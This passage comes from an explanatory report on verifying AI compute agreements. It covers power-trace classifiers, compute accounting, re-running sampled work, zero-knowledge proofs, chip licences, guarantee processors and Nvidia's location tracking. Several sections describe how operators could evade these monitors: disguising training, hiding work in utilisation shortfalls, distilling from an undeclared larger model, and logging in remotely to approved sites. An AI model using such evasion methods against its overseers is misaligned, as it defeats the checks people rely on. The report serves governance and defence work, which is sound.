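Kimpson also tried the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained only on ordinary recordings labelled 2.4 per cent of prompt-processing windows as training, but missed one run of hidden training completely. The other, which was also trained on recordings of disguised training, caught the hidden run but labelled every prompt-processing window as training. This was a severe test, because Kimpson's model was far smaller than any in the original study and the recording equipment was set up differently. But a verifier's equipment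 and workloads would also differ from the laboratory's, and the verifier could not tell from the published classifiers which result to expect.

Deliberate disguise lowers detection, at least until the classifier has learned from examples of it. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds and let the classifier learn from each round before the next. It then recognised every disguise it had learned from. It averaged 95.2 per cent on unfamiliar disguises, excluding two families whose designers had studied the classifier, on which it averaged 43 and 87 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises that were new to their classifier. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent in the fourth. Adding a rule written for the fourth raised its result to at least 98 per cent.

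If recall fell to 43 per cent in the example of 1,000 chips and the false-positive rate stayed the same, one window would give about 4 correct flags and 30 false ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

Disguise also slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp's four examples reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs, but the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. Whether this deters an operator depends on how much spare computing power it has. An army fine-tuning one modest model could probably spare the extra computation more easily than a developer training the largest model in the world.

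### The same computation for different purposes

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of computation. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an image model on 100,000 scans labelled by type of tumour, and an air force fine-tunes the same model on 100,000 aerial photographs labelled by type of vehicle, with the same image size and settings. Their chips do the same multiplications in the same order, move the same amount of data and update the parameters the same number of times. The classifier correctly labels both runs as training, so the likelihood ratio for military use is 1, as it was for the cooling plant.

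Finer categories wouldn't separate civilian from military uses either. Tang and colleagues could distinguish U-Net, a design for finding objects in images, from designs for processing language, but the hospital and the air force might both use U-Net.

The numbers in the calculation do affect the traces a little. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy a chip spends on an operation depends partly on the values it multiplies. A very sensitive probe might therefore register some difference between scans and aerial photographs. But a classifier would need labelled recordings of military work to learn that difference, and armies have little reason to provide them. It would also learn to recognise particular collections of pictures, and the next military collection might look quite different.

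More powerful measurements might reveal what is being computed. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks, and even text that users had typed. Such content could reveal a computation's purpose, but an inspector able to recover it could also steal a company's model or read a ministry's questions. Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their counters reveal nothing about the model or its data. That makes their method easier for an operator to accept, but it also prevents the method from distinguishing the hospital's computing from the air force's.

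Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries to tell civilian from military computing by its physical traces. The MIT data has a military connection, because an Air Force contract helped pay for the work, and *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) includes the data in a set of research problems for the US Department of the Air Force. But the data is labelled by network design, and the stated aim was to run data centres better.

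Information about purpose would have to come from somewhere other than physical traces. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that research institutions declare their military funding and keep military models and infrastructure separate from civilian ones. If they did, a verifier would know from the declarations which machines were military, and could use physical traces to check what kind of work those machines did.

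### Whether training is still the right thing to detect

Workload classification is most useful when permission depends on the kind of computation. If a lease allows only inference, evidence of training is evidence of a breach, whoever the tenant is. Regulatory thresholds also refer to training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

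To enforce such thresholds, a verifier has to measure the amount of training as well as detect it. Physical traces are much weaker evidence of amounts. In their paper on covert computation, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work could run without the total energy use giving it away. From measurements on A100s, the worst case was 1.16 times everything the machine could have computed in its declared number format. When the verifier had much more information, and could repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If that held for the 100 MW site, whose chips could do at most about 6.4 × 10²⁶ 16-bit FLOP in 90 days, the hidden amount could still be

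0.059 × 6.4 × 10²⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or nearly four training runs at the European threshold.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between training and inference that the classifiers rely on, because it combines inference with parameter updates. Neither of the 2026 experiments reports a test of it. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for such a run, with 800 generating attempts at a task and 200 updating the model. A perfect classifier that looked at each chip separately would correctly label the 800 as inference, but it would miss four-fifths of the chips helping to produce the new model. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether those chips count towards a cap on training, and a verifier would then need to know where their output went.

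## Checking that a data centre did only the work it declared

A verifier using a classifier has to infer what a chip is doing from its physical traces alone. The task is easier if the operator must first declare every job, because the verifier then only has to check whether the chip's activity matches the declaration. The IAEA similarly checks that a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and complete.

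Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to computing power in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Their proposal covers jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. Operators would declare the large clusters they own and the work they do on them, including the models, data and code. No company would hand these to a rival state, so the operator would load them onto machines that both sides had vetted. The verifier could run agreed tests there but take away only a short answer, such as yes or no.

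### Four things to establish

To be confident that no large job broke the rules, the verifier has to establish four things.

- **Accuracy:** the operator really did the declared work, so the declared code and data produced the declared model or answers.
- **Compliance:** the declared work meets the rules, for example because the model passed a required safety test.
- **Full accounting:** the known sites did no large job that the operator left out of the declaration.
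- **No hidden sites:** the operator has no other large collection of chips, in one building or spread over many.

An operator who wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Perfect meters at every declared site would achieve little if the operator had a hidden cluster elsewhere.

Some cases need only one of the four checks. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state may own, the verifier only has to look for hidden sites. A retailer that wants to prove it ran its shopping recommender only has to show that its declaration is accurate. But proving that a company's chips did no large job for an army takes all four checks, because a single undeclared job would make the claim false.

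Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors combined with re-running some of the work, whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could in principle provide all four checks, and using several together would guard against the failure of any one.

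### Records kept by the chips

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips' system software, which has access to both code and data.

1. A security feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with system software that the verifier accepts.
2. The operator labels each job as training or inference and marks where the model and the data are in memory.
3. The system software checks these labels against the code and the way the data moves.
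4. The chip signs a certificate of which code and data produced the result. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a device about its own activity.
5. The chip keeps a secure count of its certificates, so the verifier will notice if the operator withholds one.

Some AI chips also offer confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's owner. A verifier could use it to test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

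All of this requires the verifier to trust the chip, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 alone in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side might also have to rely on chips that the other had designed. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also finds it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas in which confidential computing takes place.)

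### Tapping the network and re-running samples

The verifier could instead attach separate devices to operators' existing chips. One such device, a network tap, copies the data passing between machines. It would work best between individual chips, but those links carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Links between servers are easier to tap, but they still carry around 100 gigabytes per second. That is enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap can't store everything.

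One solution is to keep a random sample. Another is to keep only a hash, a short string that is calculated from the data and changes if the data changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps that hash all traffic into and out of a cluster. When an operator later produces the data for an audit, the auditor can use the hash to check that it matches what passed through the cable.

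The auditor still has to confirm that the data belongs to the declared job, and the most direct way is to repeat some of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. To check inference, the auditor reruns a sample of the recorded questions through the declared model. The auditor can check a weather simulation in the same way, by restarting it from a saved state of the atmosphere.

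Suppose a training record has 3,000 segments and 150 of them, or 5 per cent, are false. If the verifier re-runs 60 random segments, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and the verifier has repeated only 2 per cent of the training. A record with only one false segment would pass this test 98 times out of 100, so researchers have added cheap tests that cover every segment. Experiments on those tests are still few, and Baker and colleagues expect that somebody may find new ways round them.

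An honest operator must also be able to pass the check. AI chips round after each addition, and the order in which they add numbers can vary between runs, so repeating the same work can give slightly different totals. For inference, the operator can remove these differences by recording the program's random choices, keeping questions in their original groups and calculating with whole numbers. For training, the verifier would probably have to accept small differences.

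Someone also has to own the machines that re-run the work. In a trusted cluster, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side repeat the work on machines it trusts and that the two then compare results. Cankaya published this working draft partly so that engineers and diplomats could point out its flaws.

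### Whether the declared jobs add up

Re-running can show that the declared jobs are real, but a site may have done other jobs as well. In compute accounting, the verifier compares the total use of the chips with the amount that the declared jobs should have needed. One version counts chip-hours. A meter on each server shows how long its chips were active, and for each job the verifier calculates

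chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and its meters show that they were all active for a full 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each chip could do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The operator declares two jobs, both with a 200-billion-parameter model.

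| | FLOP | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 5 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 4.2 million |
| Processing 2 trillion tokens for a chatbot | 8 × 10²³ | 20% | 1.1 million |
| **Declared total** | | | **5.3 million** |
| **Measured total** | | | **7.2 million** |

The declaration leaves 1.9 million chip-hours unaccounted for, or 27 per cent of the month's capacity. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for an undeclared training run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half the size of the declared one.

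But the operator may have run the chips inefficiently. At 30 per cent utilisation for training and 15 per cent for the chatbot, the same two jobs would take 7.0 million chip-hours and account for almost the whole month. A verifier that assumes high utilisation will suspect inefficient operators of cheating, while one that assumes low utilisation will give efficient operators room to hide work. Baker and colleagues would assume utilisation close to the best that similar clusters achieve, and would offer slower operators technical help to reach it.

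A shortfall is therefore a reason to ask questions. The verifier could first request an explanation, then re-run more of the work or interview more staff. If doubt remained, the parties could let inspectors see more than the agreement normally allows, and in an extreme case the verifier could demand that the cluster stop while the investigation continued. Arms-control treaties have often set up permanent commissions to settle such doubts early.

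Small jobs are much harder to catch. A verifier that tolerated a shortfall of 5 per cent, or 360,000 chip-hours, would be strict, since the best limit Kimpson and colleagues derived from power measurements was 5.9 per cent. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of military text takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 29 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. More than 12,000 such jobs would fit within the tolerated shortfall.

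### Recognising the permitted work

Monitoring the pattern of a chip's power use could narrow that margin. The verifier records the pattern that declared jobs produce and raises an alarm when the chip does anything else, instead of adding up chip-hours. In November 2026, Kimpson published what seems to be the first test of this approach with sensors outside the chip. Unlike earlier classifiers, which learned from examples of forbidden work, the detector learned only from permitted work, which in the experiment meant idling, reading users' questions and generating text.

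Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and made 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides its examples at random. Unusual examples take fewer divisions to separate from the rest, so the detector scored each five-second window by how easily it could be separated. It used the same three-in-five rule for alarms as Kimpson's classifier.

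On a day Kimpson had set aside for testing, the chip switched between text generation and short bursts of hidden training that lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted in the test, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, which made most of the test easy. The false alarm occurred while it was idle. During the 28 minutes of text generation, this monitor raised no false alarms and the classifier raised three. That period was so short that the monitor's true rate on a busy chip could still be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site. The 82,000 chips in the earlier example of a 100 MW data centre would produce about 9,300 an hour, unless the verifier combined readings from many chips.

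The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and nobody designed the hidden training to defeat this detector. A commercial site with hundreds of customers would have many more kinds of permitted work to record.

The result depends on reference recordings that are genuine and cover all the permitted work. Otherwise, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that it has failed. Kimpson compares this to a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but must first establish that the template is a real warhead. The verifier would have to watch the recordings being made, and probably spread them over several days. In a rough test, a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days.

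An alarm in this system means that the chip is doing undeclared work, not necessarily training, let alone military work. The monitor stayed in alarm almost constantly while the chip did harmless, undeclared non-AI work. That is the right response if an agreement requires operators to declare every job, because an undeclared job is then unauthorised whatever its purpose. But if the air force from the earlier example ran its job on a chip declared for the hospital's fine-tuning, the monitor would raise no alarm, because the calculations are the same.

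### Inspectors, staff and intelligence agencies

Many of these devices don't exist yet, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as currently deployable. Inspectors at a declared site could count chips, examine the seals on meters, and look for power cables or generators that bypass the meters. They could also compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. The operator's staff would accompany the inspectors throughout each visit, and cameras designed to reveal tampering could watch the equipment between visits.

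Visits to declared sites can't rule out undeclared ones. To look for those, the verifier could follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, though it would also have to trace millions of chips that have already left the factory. Satellites would help find large buildings. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the expectation that satellites can find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and there has been little research into finding sites that their owners actively conceal.

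People who work at a data centre may know things that no meter records. Large AI projects involve many such people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier secures. Each employee could check the declarations about their own work there and privately report anything false. If all visits lasted the same length of time, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Interviews could also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything but give inconsistent answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviewing staff.

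Testimony from staff may be the most useful evidence for telling civilian from military work, because staff often know the purpose of a job. An engineer who has spent a month labelling tanks knows what the labels are for, even if the training run looks like one for a hospital. But a small military project needs few people, and its managers can choose them for their loyalty and tell each of them very little. As AI takes over more engineering work, the number of potential witnesses will fall further.

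National intelligence agencies can investigate without the operator's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other states may find it hard to check an agency's claims, particularly if it won't reveal its sources.

### Testing declared work for military content

A verifier with access to the model, data and code can test for military content directly. Baker and colleagues' examples of possible rules include restricting large models specialised for military purposes. The parties could define this restriction through the training data, for instance by limiting the use of weapons data.

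The inspector could now tell the hospital from the air force, whose power traces were indistinguishable, without seeing any of their scans or photographs. An agreed program on a trusted cluster could examine the declared images and report whether more than, say, 1 per cent showed military vehicles. Re-running part of the training would confirm that the operator had used those images.

The test still measures content, which is only evidence of purpose. Traffic planners, like armies, train models on aerial photographs of vehicles, and an army's forecast of spare parts may contain only part numbers and dates. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as weapons data, and an operator would try to keep its data just outside that definition. Baker and colleagues leave others to write such rules and warn that technical rules may not fully capture the aims behind them.

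They also point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, which their system would miss because it covers only large jobs. The 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning above are an example. A rule on military data would therefore work best for a very large model built for an army, and it isn't clear that armies will need many of those when they can adapt commercial models.

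An AI data centre may also do work that isn't AI, such as simulating airflow. The verifier could re-run the simulation, or simply examine the code or the movement of data and classify the job as non-AI. Either would be enough under an agreement that only covers AI. But the classification wouldn't show whether the air was flowing round a lorry or a missile, so somebody would have to look at the shape in the simulation to find out.

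For a general-purpose model that is already in service, even complete access to the model and its training data isn't enough to tell civilian from military use, because the same model can answer a shop's questions about stock and an army's. The purpose of each job depends on the prompt (the text that the user sends) and on who the user is. Either a shop or an army could ask which depots will run short of brake pads next week, and only the name on the account would show which of them had asked.

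Prompts are also among the most sensitive data a verifier could ask for. They can contain medical histories or classified intelligence, and some AI companies let customers choose not to have their prompts stored. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this exposure. The provider could delete prompts after a few days or store only a random sample. Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request, while small customers could simply state that their use complied.

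These protections suit a search for large violations better than a search for military ones. Suppose an army sends one in every 100,000 prompts that a service receives, and the verifier examines a random sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains even one of the army's prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or less than 10 per cent. The exemption for small customers might also cover a military unit that uses the service lightly. A larger sample and fewer exemptions would expose more civilians' questions, and governments would be especially reluctant to let a rival's program read their own.

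### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check that a claim is correct without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026). For example, a developer might prove that an agreed program found no weapons data in a training set while keeping the set secret.

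The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it, then runs the agreed program. The developer also produces a mathematical proof that the program gave the stated answer when run on the committed data. If the answer is false, it is practically impossible to produce a proof that passes the verifier's check.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they prove. Some prove that a particular model produced an answer. Others prove that each training step used the committed data and parameters, which is most practical for fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the model. A third kind proves only one property of the training, such as that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor chooses. These proofs take less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of training steps.

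Full proofs are far too slow for most large models. According to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, proving a single answer from a model with billions of parameters can take hundreds of seconds. They propose a faster check in which the operator commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals a few that lie on randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. An operator who had secretly used a substantially different model would probably fail. However, the evidence is statistical, and the operator has to disclose some of the intermediate results.

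*Beyond Training* (2026) says zero-knowledge proofs of inference still need research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. It adds that signed evidence is only as useful as the authority that checks it, so states would also need a shared body whose checks they all recognised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also puts hardware attestation of narrow claims in the research stage, including claims that a developer did not use a certain data set or stayed below a limit on computation. The 2026 work on reducing leakage in six verification tasks is at a similarly early stage.

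Confidential computing is faster than a zero-knowledge proof but again requires trust in the chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, expects basic versions of secure model testing to be available soon. Its *Summary* (2026) cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that researchers still struggle to measure what the most capable models can do. Interest in the field is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

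Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof covers only the data and the job that the operator committed to. A company could prove that its declared training set contained no weapons data while training a targeting model in another hall. These proofs help establish the accuracy and compliance of declared work, but the verifier still needs meters, inspectors or informants to find undeclared work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort to install simple verification devices and build a data centre that both sides had checked. It is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, where it expects severe political obstacles. Once an army has copied a finished model onto a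 drone, the model runs on the drone's own chip, so no data centre's declaration covers its use.

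## Chips that limit or refuse work

Detecting a breach with meters or inspectors doesn't stop it, so several researchers have proposed chips that enforce some rules themselves by slowing down or stopping when a job fails a check. A chip's circuits can test conditions such as whether a message carries the right digital signature, how many operations the chip has done, which other chips it is connected to, or whether its code matches an approved version. They can't test a job's purpose, so each design has to test something else instead.

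### A licence that runs out

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, credits the researcher James Petrie with the most detailed design for an off-switch inside a chip. The design relies on digital signatures. A licensing authority signs a message with a secret key, and a chip that holds the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

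1. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key permanently into the chip.
2. The chip generates a random number, which the operator sends to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number together with an allowance of use. The signed message is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds the allowance to a counter. The next request will have a new number, so the operator can't use the same licence twice.
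5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the circuit cuts off logic that the chip needs, and the chip stops working properly.

Petrie would put about 10,000 copies of this circuit on each chip, so that an attacker who disabled one would gain very little. At 40,000 transistors each, the copies would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 would be tight if the circuit must also resist attackers who try to read its secrets from its power use.

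A RAND report describes a milder version, in which the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel has sold a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

Suppose an exporting state lets a cloud company in Malaysia buy 1,000 chips of this milder kind, each as fast as an H100, on condition that it rents them only to approved customers. Each licence allows 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

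| Day | What happens | Allowance left per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority checks the company's papers and issues a licence for each chip. | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 40 | An auditor discovers that the company has rented chips to an unapproved customer. The authority decides not to renew. | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 87 | The licences run out. The company asks for new ones, the authority refuses, and the chips slow to 1 per cent. | 0 |

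Between day 40 and day 87, the chips can still do a total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Weekly licences would shorten this overrun to a few days, but a week-long fault at the licensing office would then slow every honest customer's chips too.

Together, the slowed chips can still perform 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, enough to finish the earlier example of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on military text in about three hours. The 1 per cent limit works against large training runs, but only a complete stop would prevent small military ones.

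The chips in this example checked a signature and a counter. An auditor discovered the unapproved customer, and the licence only gave the authority a way to respond. A valid licence can therefore serve as evidence of authorisation by whoever holds the signing key. It could serve as evidence of civilian use only if the authority licensed nobody but civilians and knew that they did not let armies use their machines.

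### Counting operations

To enforce an allowance in FLOP, a chip must count its operations. The cheapest approach, which the RAND report suggests, is to add limits set by a licence to the H100's existing counters, one of which counts operations. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware (the chip's built-in software) can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat.

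A cap on training is harder to enforce because thousands of chips work on the same model, and no single counter shows the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each chip attach a signed receipt to every result it passes on, stating how much computation went into that result.

Adding up the receipts can count the same work twice. If chip A does 4 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C, which add 3 and 2 units, B's receipt is for 7 units and C's is for 6. Both include A's 4 units, so they add up to 13, although the three chips did only 9. The receipts therefore have to record where each unit came from. The system can then report only that the total is, for example, fewer than 10 units, and keep the details private.

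It isn't yet clear how to stop an operator from bringing in uncounted computation disguised as training data. A developer might train a model above the cap, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model. The computation recorded in the smaller model's receipts would stay below the cap, even though much of its ability came from the larger model.

A meter measures how much computing a chip does. That amount can show whether use is authorised if the rule is a cap, but it doesn't show whether a job is civilian.

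### Limiting which chips can work together

Another approach lets each chip run at full speed but stops an operator from combining many of them. In the RAND report's "fixed set", an authority approves a specific group of chips. Each chip uses a secret key to prove its identity to the others, and exchanges data at full speed within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. One proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comments, would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

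*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. A slow connection hampers training much more than inference. If several such groups trained a 100-billion-parameter model together, each would have to share its gradients, the values used to update the model. At two bytes per parameter, these come to 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send at 1 megabyte per second. An ordinary training run makes such an exchange about once a second. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes of text, so the same connection could carry 500 answers a second. That is roughly as many as 128 H100s could produce with this model at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

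With newer training methods, chips exchange data much less often. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, which were spread across continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A group with an outside connection of 1 gigabyte per second could send its 200 gigabytes in 200 seconds, well within the 38 minutes. To prevent such training, the limit would have to be much lower than 1 gigabyte per second, but a very low limit would also obstruct large weather simulations, whose chips constantly exchange data. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

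The fixed set and the bandwidth limit both test chips' connections, and they can serve as a test of authorisation if the rule limits cluster size. Neither distinguishes civilian from military work. A group of 128 chips could fine-tune the model on military text in about 14 minutes without an outside connection.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues want one device that could apply all these rules and others not yet written. They would add a small guarantee processor to each AI chip and seal both, with the chip's memory, in a tamper-proof enclosure.

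1. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect both instructions and data.
2. The guarantee processor compares the job with a set of rules. These might require a current licence, an approved location, a total below a cap or a particular version of the code.
3. It then lets the job run or blocks it. In a purely verifying version it blocks nothing, and only signs statements about what the chip has done.
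4. It encrypts data leaving the enclosure, so that only the intended recipient can read it.
5. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The circuit can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. It works separately from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

The owner would have to install new firmware at intervals, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor would stop the chip. This would keep the security up to date and allow the rules to change.

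*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what the guarantee processor needs. It must be fast enough to do the checks and able to resist physical attacks that get past the enclosure. It also needs a secure source of random numbers and a reliable clock, since an operator who could turn the clock back could keep using an expired licence.

A guarantee processor can't establish a user's intent, even with access to every instruction. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for security flaws, which performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. They expect that inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to supply the context needed to tell military from civilian work.

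One proposed rule comes closer to separating civilian from military use. Guarantee processors could encrypt a finished model so that only approved devices can decrypt it. If all the approved devices were in known civilian data centres, a state could show that it was not secretly running its civilian models in military systems. An army couldn't run such a model on a drone just by copying it there, because the drone's chip would not be approved to decrypt it.

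The chip still tests only the identity of the receiving device. That identity can serve as a proxy for civilian use if somebody has inspected the approved data centres and checks who uses them. Otherwise a military officer could log in to one remotely and use the model there. The guarantee processor could also confirm that the provider had switched on a filter against military requests, but not that the filter recognised them all.

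### How far along the designs are

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms by how ready they are to deploy. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table shows the grades for the designs above and for region locking, which disables a chip that cannot confirm its location, for example by measuring signal delay.

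| Design | What the chip tests | What passing can stand in for | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | A signature and a remaining allowance | "Authorised" by the holder of the signing key | Requires R&D |
| Operation meter | Quantity | "Authorised" under a cap on computation | Requires R&D |
| Region lock | Place | "Authorised" where permission depends on location | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
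| Fixed set or bandwidth limit | Connections | "Authorised" under a limit on cluster size | Speculative inside chips; near-term with outside equipment |
| Guarantee processor | All of these, plus code, data and a model's destination | "Authorised"; "civilian" only with a list of inspected sites | Requires R&D |

The review's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Mechanisms that already work, such as billing records, export controls and a cloud provider's power to suspend an account, mostly suit a government supervising its own companies. A treaty between rivals would need secure meters, proofs of how a model was trained and enforcement inside the hardware, most of which the review places in its two lowest grades.

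Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and that the new chips would need another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the companies had started in April 2026, the chips would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034. By then the features might be harder to impose, because China is investing heavily to end its dependence on the few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that dominate the manufacture of advanced chips.

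Equipment added to existing chips could be ready sooner. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then retrofit it. Petrie and colleagues suggest using a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure.

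### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Nvidia has put into use, is much simpler than any of these designs. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, and it lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

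Nvidia's location-tracking software uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Nvidia gave no start date for requiring overseas customers to deploy the software, and cautions against treating it as a remote shutdown system.

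The US Congress is close to making some such check compulsory through the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Either replies to timed signals or periodic inspections would be enough.

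Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so a law enacted in December 2026 might not bring them into force until December 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. A smuggler who knew the date could prepare, as the men accused of setting up replica servers allegedly did.

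The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for a basic location check.

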